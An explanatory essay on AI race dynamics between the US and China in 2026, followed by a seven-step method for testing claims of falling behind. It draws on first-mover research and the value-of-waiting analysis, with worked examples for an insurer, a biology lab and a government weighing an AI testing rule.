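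Chinese officials were suspicious even when American companies proposed slowing AI development in September 2026. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal part of a Cold War playbook.

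They had some reason to be suspicious. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that Amodei also used his essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. To Beijing, a plan for a slower pace and tighter controls could easily look like an attempt to preserve America's lead.

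Some Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that Americans who wanted to slow AI down and Americans who refused to stop were both trying to contain China. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was citing *Global Times*, so these experts may not be representative.) If both speeding up and slowing down are taken as hostile, no American decision about the pace of AI can change the belief. The experts thought a slowdown would help the United States, and Trump made a similar mistake when he wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

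Onlookers can then take the two refusals as proof of a race. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, says in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that he had suspected the companies' calls were only for show. After reading that China was the reason the United States wouldn't slow down, he thought the companies' sincerity hardly mattered, and compared the moment to the atomic arms race.

So far, these reactions are mostly words, and they don't show that China sped up its AI development because of what Americans said in September. A little less than two weeks later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Jervis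 also thinks a series of small agreements can build trust, because neither side loses much if the other breaks one.

The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up won't let either government check how capable the other's AI is or whether the other has slowed its development. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out sharing more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." As long as both governments think this way, each will have to judge the other mainly by its public models, chip purchases and speeches.

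## How to test a claim that one is falling behind

Researchers and managers also have to judge their rivals from the outside, often within days. Someone reports that a competitor is pulling ahead and proposes to publish early, buy a system or drop a rule. Seven steps help to show whether the report justifies the hurry, and many claims fail at the first or second.

### 1. Name the rival and the prize

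"We're falling behind in AI" is too vague to test. An insurer can test a more specific prediction, such as that a particular competitor will settle claims in two days by spring and win over customers whose policies are up for renewal.

The best evidence is what the rival has already done, such as a product on sale, a paper with data or a law in force. A manager can try the competitor's product and ask departing customers why they left. A researcher can check preprints and conference programmes, and an official can read the other government's budget as well as its strategy. A plan is easy to mistake for an achievement, and the Western governments that feared Japan's Fifth Generation computers were reacting largely to a ten-year plan.

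If nobody can say who is ahead or what they would win, the claim is so far only a fear of missing out.

### 2. Ask what second place gets

Second place gets nothing in a contest for a single contract, but in other contests it can be worth nearly as much as first. Past contests in the same field are the best guide to how much coming second loses, because participants can misjudge it. Structural biologists, for example, greatly overestimated how many citations a paper loses when it is scooped.

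Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, questioned the evidence for a common assumption in business, that the first company in a market will keep it. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their market on average, but the main databases left out companies that had failed and let the others report for themselves whether they were pioneers. In one database, 52 percent of companies said they were. Golder and Tellis instead identified the first seller of each product from 450 articles and 125 books, written as close to the events as possible. Their main results cover 36 product categories.

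| | First company to sell the product | Market leader during early growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling it under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers did.

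The table doesn't prove that waiting is better. A company counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded, so late entrants that failed don't appear in the right-hand column. Golder and Tellis also measured market share, not profit, and a pioneer may earn large profits before it disappears.

Golder and Tellis classify Xerox as a latecomer because 3M sold a copier first, but Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if researchers can define markets narrowly enough, they can call every leader a pioneer, and nobody can test the theory. Reclassifying one category out of 36 would also change the failure rate by less than three percentage points.

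Lieberman and Montgomery conclude that pioneers do tend to have larger market shares, but that the evidence on survival is mixed. In one study they cite, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. They are suspicious of any claim about a first-mover advantage that doesn't explain where it comes from, and give four possible sources:

- technology that others can't easily copy
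- scarce resources that the first company can secure
- customers who would find it expensive to switch
- a product that becomes more useful as more people use it

Rapid technical progress seems to weaken the advantage of entering a market first. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often in categories where later versions of the technology were much better. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a study of industrial goods, finds that pioneers survived better than early followers when the product improved on an old one, but not when it was really new. In industries with several generations of products, Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that entering early helped only companies with strong technology.

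The market for AI models partly fits this pattern. OpenAI had a long head start with ChatGPT, but in April 2026 Anthropic passed it among businesses that use the expense platform Ramp. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026) reports that 34.4 percent of these businesses paid for Anthropic's products and 32.3 percent for OpenAI's. The company in second place still gets customers, since many businesses buy from both. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) puts the share that buy from both at 16 percent, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

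But customers don't always switch easily. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of teams changed providers in a year. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that most users soon leave a model, but those for whom it was the first to solve an important problem tend to stay. So being the first to solve a customer's problem may matter more than being the first to market.

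### 3. Compare the gap with the delay

The gap should be measured in time so that it can be compared with the proposed delay. A company that is six months ahead and spends six weeks on safety checks will still be at least four and a half months ahead if its rival keeps the same pace. If a company is two years behind, skipping those checks won't be enough to catch up.

The result depends on the test, as the estimates of China's lag show, so it's better to use several tests, including some that neither side chose. A common error is to count everything a rival has instead of what it can use. For example, a count of a company's software licences would include those of staff who never log in.

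Adoption figures can also mislead. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp's data. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure for that month as 55.9 percent and explains that it covers businesses in Ramp's sample and counts any payment, however small. The median business spends only $16.32 per employee a month on AI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). A manager who sees only the headline figure could easily conclude that most competitors have rebuilt their companies around AI.

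### 4. Check what the rival wants and how it would respond

A rival's job advertisements, purchases and budget are good evidence of its goals, because they show what it is giving up other things to pursue. They are better evidence than one's own goals, which people tend to assume a rival shares. For example, a competitor that is hiring salespeople is probably not about to build a new model.

To predict how a rival would respond, one can look at what it did last time. If it brought forward its own launch after an earlier announcement, hurrying may gain very little. If it mostly copies, it may slow down when the leader does. Researchers can often ask each other. Companies have to be more careful, because competition law limits what they can agree on.

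### 5. Look for losses among those who went slower

If adopting AI slowly does as much harm as people say, some slow adopters should already have lost customers, staff or grants. The best way to check is to compare similar organisations that adopted AI at different times, using figures from before and after adoption.

Surveys of returns on AI can't establish whether a company is falling behind, because they don't show what happened to companies that waited. The Belfer Center at Harvard reviewed several surveys in which most respondents reported no value from AI yet, and one from the Wharton School in which 74 percent reported a positive return. Such surveys may help a company decide whether AI is worth buying.

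Memory is also unreliable, because people remember the famous companies that moved too slowly and forget the ones that hurried and failed. Records from the time help. Golder and Tellis quote a 1960s magazine that called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

Finding no losses doesn't disprove the claim, since losses may come later or affect everyone equally. But someone who predicts a loss within a year should be able to point to early signs of it.

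### 6. Ask who gains if people believe the claim

The person making the claim may benefit if others believe it. A supplier can gain a sale, a consultant a contract and a head of department a larger budget. The claim therefore needs confirmation from someone with less to gain, though it would be a mistake to reject it for that reason alone.

Golder and Tellis asked four questions about every source, and the same questions work for claims about AI. Is the person able to know? Does the person have an interest in the answer? Have they been accurate before? Does anyone else confirm the claim? The second question often counts against executive surveys, because many of their sponsors sell AI.

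### 7. Decide in advance what would change the decision

The insurer might write that it will buy the system if the competitor takes more than 2 percent of its customers by June, and will otherwise wait until December. It should also name the person who will check the number. Those who want to wait also need to state a condition for acting, or they can put off the decision indefinitely.

A condition is useless if every result leads to the same decision, as happens when people think no lead over China is ever large enough.

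### How much is it worth to wait?

Even if delay causes a real loss, the benefit of waiting may be larger. Suppose the insurer is considering an AI system that costs 10 million, which the insurer can't recover. The system is equally likely to return 18 million or 4 million, and the insurer will know which if it waits a year.

If the insurer invests now, its average profit is half of 18 plus half of 4, minus 10, which is 1 million. That looks like a good reason to go ahead.

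If it waits, it will invest only after good news. It then makes 18 − 10 = 8 million, minus *L*, the part of the good return it loses to rivals by waiting. After bad news, it spends nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of (8 − *L*).

| Return lost to rivals (*L*), in millions | Value of investing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

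Hurrying is worthwhile only if a year's delay would lose the insurer more than 6 million, a third of the good return. The threshold is 6 million because waiting avoids a loss of that size if the news is bad, and bad news is as likely as good. The claim "we'll lose customers if we wait" therefore doesn't justify hurrying unless the insurer knows roughly how many it would lose.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares building a factory now with waiting a year. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. With interest at 10 percent, building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386, even though waiting means giving up the first year's income. Pindyck accepts that firms can't always wait, for instance when a competitor is about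 to enter a market with room for only one. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculate that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost, whereas the insurer's average return is only 1.1 times the cost.

The insurer's example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Discounting.** Money that comes later is worth less. At 10 percent a year, the threshold falls slightly, from 6 million to 5.8 million.
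- **Learning by doing.** If starting now taught the staff enough to raise the good return to 20 million, investing now would be worth 2 million, and the threshold would fall to 4 million.
- **Partial investment.** The insurer could try the system in one office. If a trial costing half a million let it keep 2 million more of the good return, the trial would be worth 1 million on average, twice its cost.
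- **Getting money back.** If the insurer could cancel after bad news and end up with 8 million instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 2 million. A monthly subscription can be cheaper still to abandon, so there is much less reason to wait before trying one.

The example also assumes that the insurer would learn more by waiting. If it would know no more in a year than it does now, it would only lose money to rivals by waiting.

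*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares buying an AI system, running a pilot and waiting, given that AI keeps improving. Faster progress can be a reason to delay a full purchase, because a system built around today's model may benefit little from later improvements. In one illustration, the owner of an installed system gets only 20 percent of those improvements. Buying is then worth −0.098 units, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the owner gets 80 percent, buying is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. So a company that can easily replace the model inside its system has less reason to wait.

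The numbers are invented, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. In the model, competition is also just a fixed penalty for waiting, and rivals don't react. The advice about pilots is still sensible. A pilot is worth paying for if the company learns something from it that will remain useful when the AI model changes, such as how to measure errors or organise its data.

### A laboratory deciding whether to publish early

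Suppose a biology laboratory has a promising result and needs two more months to check it. A student has heard that another group is working on the same protein. The laboratory should first find out whether the other group is trying to answer the same question, perhaps by looking up its recent talks or writing to it. The two groups might agree to submit their papers together.

If they can't agree, a rough calculation helps. Suppose the other group has a 10 percent chance of publishing within two months, and publishing second would reduce the paper's citations by 21 percent, as in structural biology. Waiting would then reduce citations by about 2 percent on average. If the checks have even a 5 percent chance of finding an error that would invalidate the paper, they are worth the time.

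The answer could be different in mathematics, where second place may be worth less and a computer can do the checking. The biologists can also compromise by doing the check most likely to reveal an error and then posting a preprint that lists the checks still to be done. They might decide in advance to do this if the other group announces a talk on the same structure.

### A government deciding whether to relax a rule

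Suppose a rule requires AI companies to test new models for 30 days before release, and the companies say the rule is putting another country ahead. A minister should ask what they expect to lose. If it is export contracts, they should be able to name some that went to a foreign competitor because of the delay. If the competitor has to pass the same test to sell in the country that made the rule, the rule gives it no advantage there.

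The minister also needs to know how far ahead or behind the companies are, and whether they can continue their research during the test, as Anthropic did during its delays. The other government might relax its rules in response, which would cancel any advantage.

Waiting for better evidence is valuable here too. *TIØ 1*, a university lecture on investment decisions, warns that politicians may change laws too soon in response to current public opinion. This applies as much to adopting a rule in a panic as to dropping one. Pindyck adds that stable and credible policy may do more than tax incentives to encourage investment. Companies may hesitate to build anything expensive in a country that often changes its rules in response to foreign announcements.

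A government could exempt low-risk models for a year and let the exemption expire unless parliament renews it. It should still be willing to drop the rule altogether. The case for relaxing the rule is good if companies can document contracts they lost because of the 30 days, and if two years of tests have found nothing that the companies' own testers missed.
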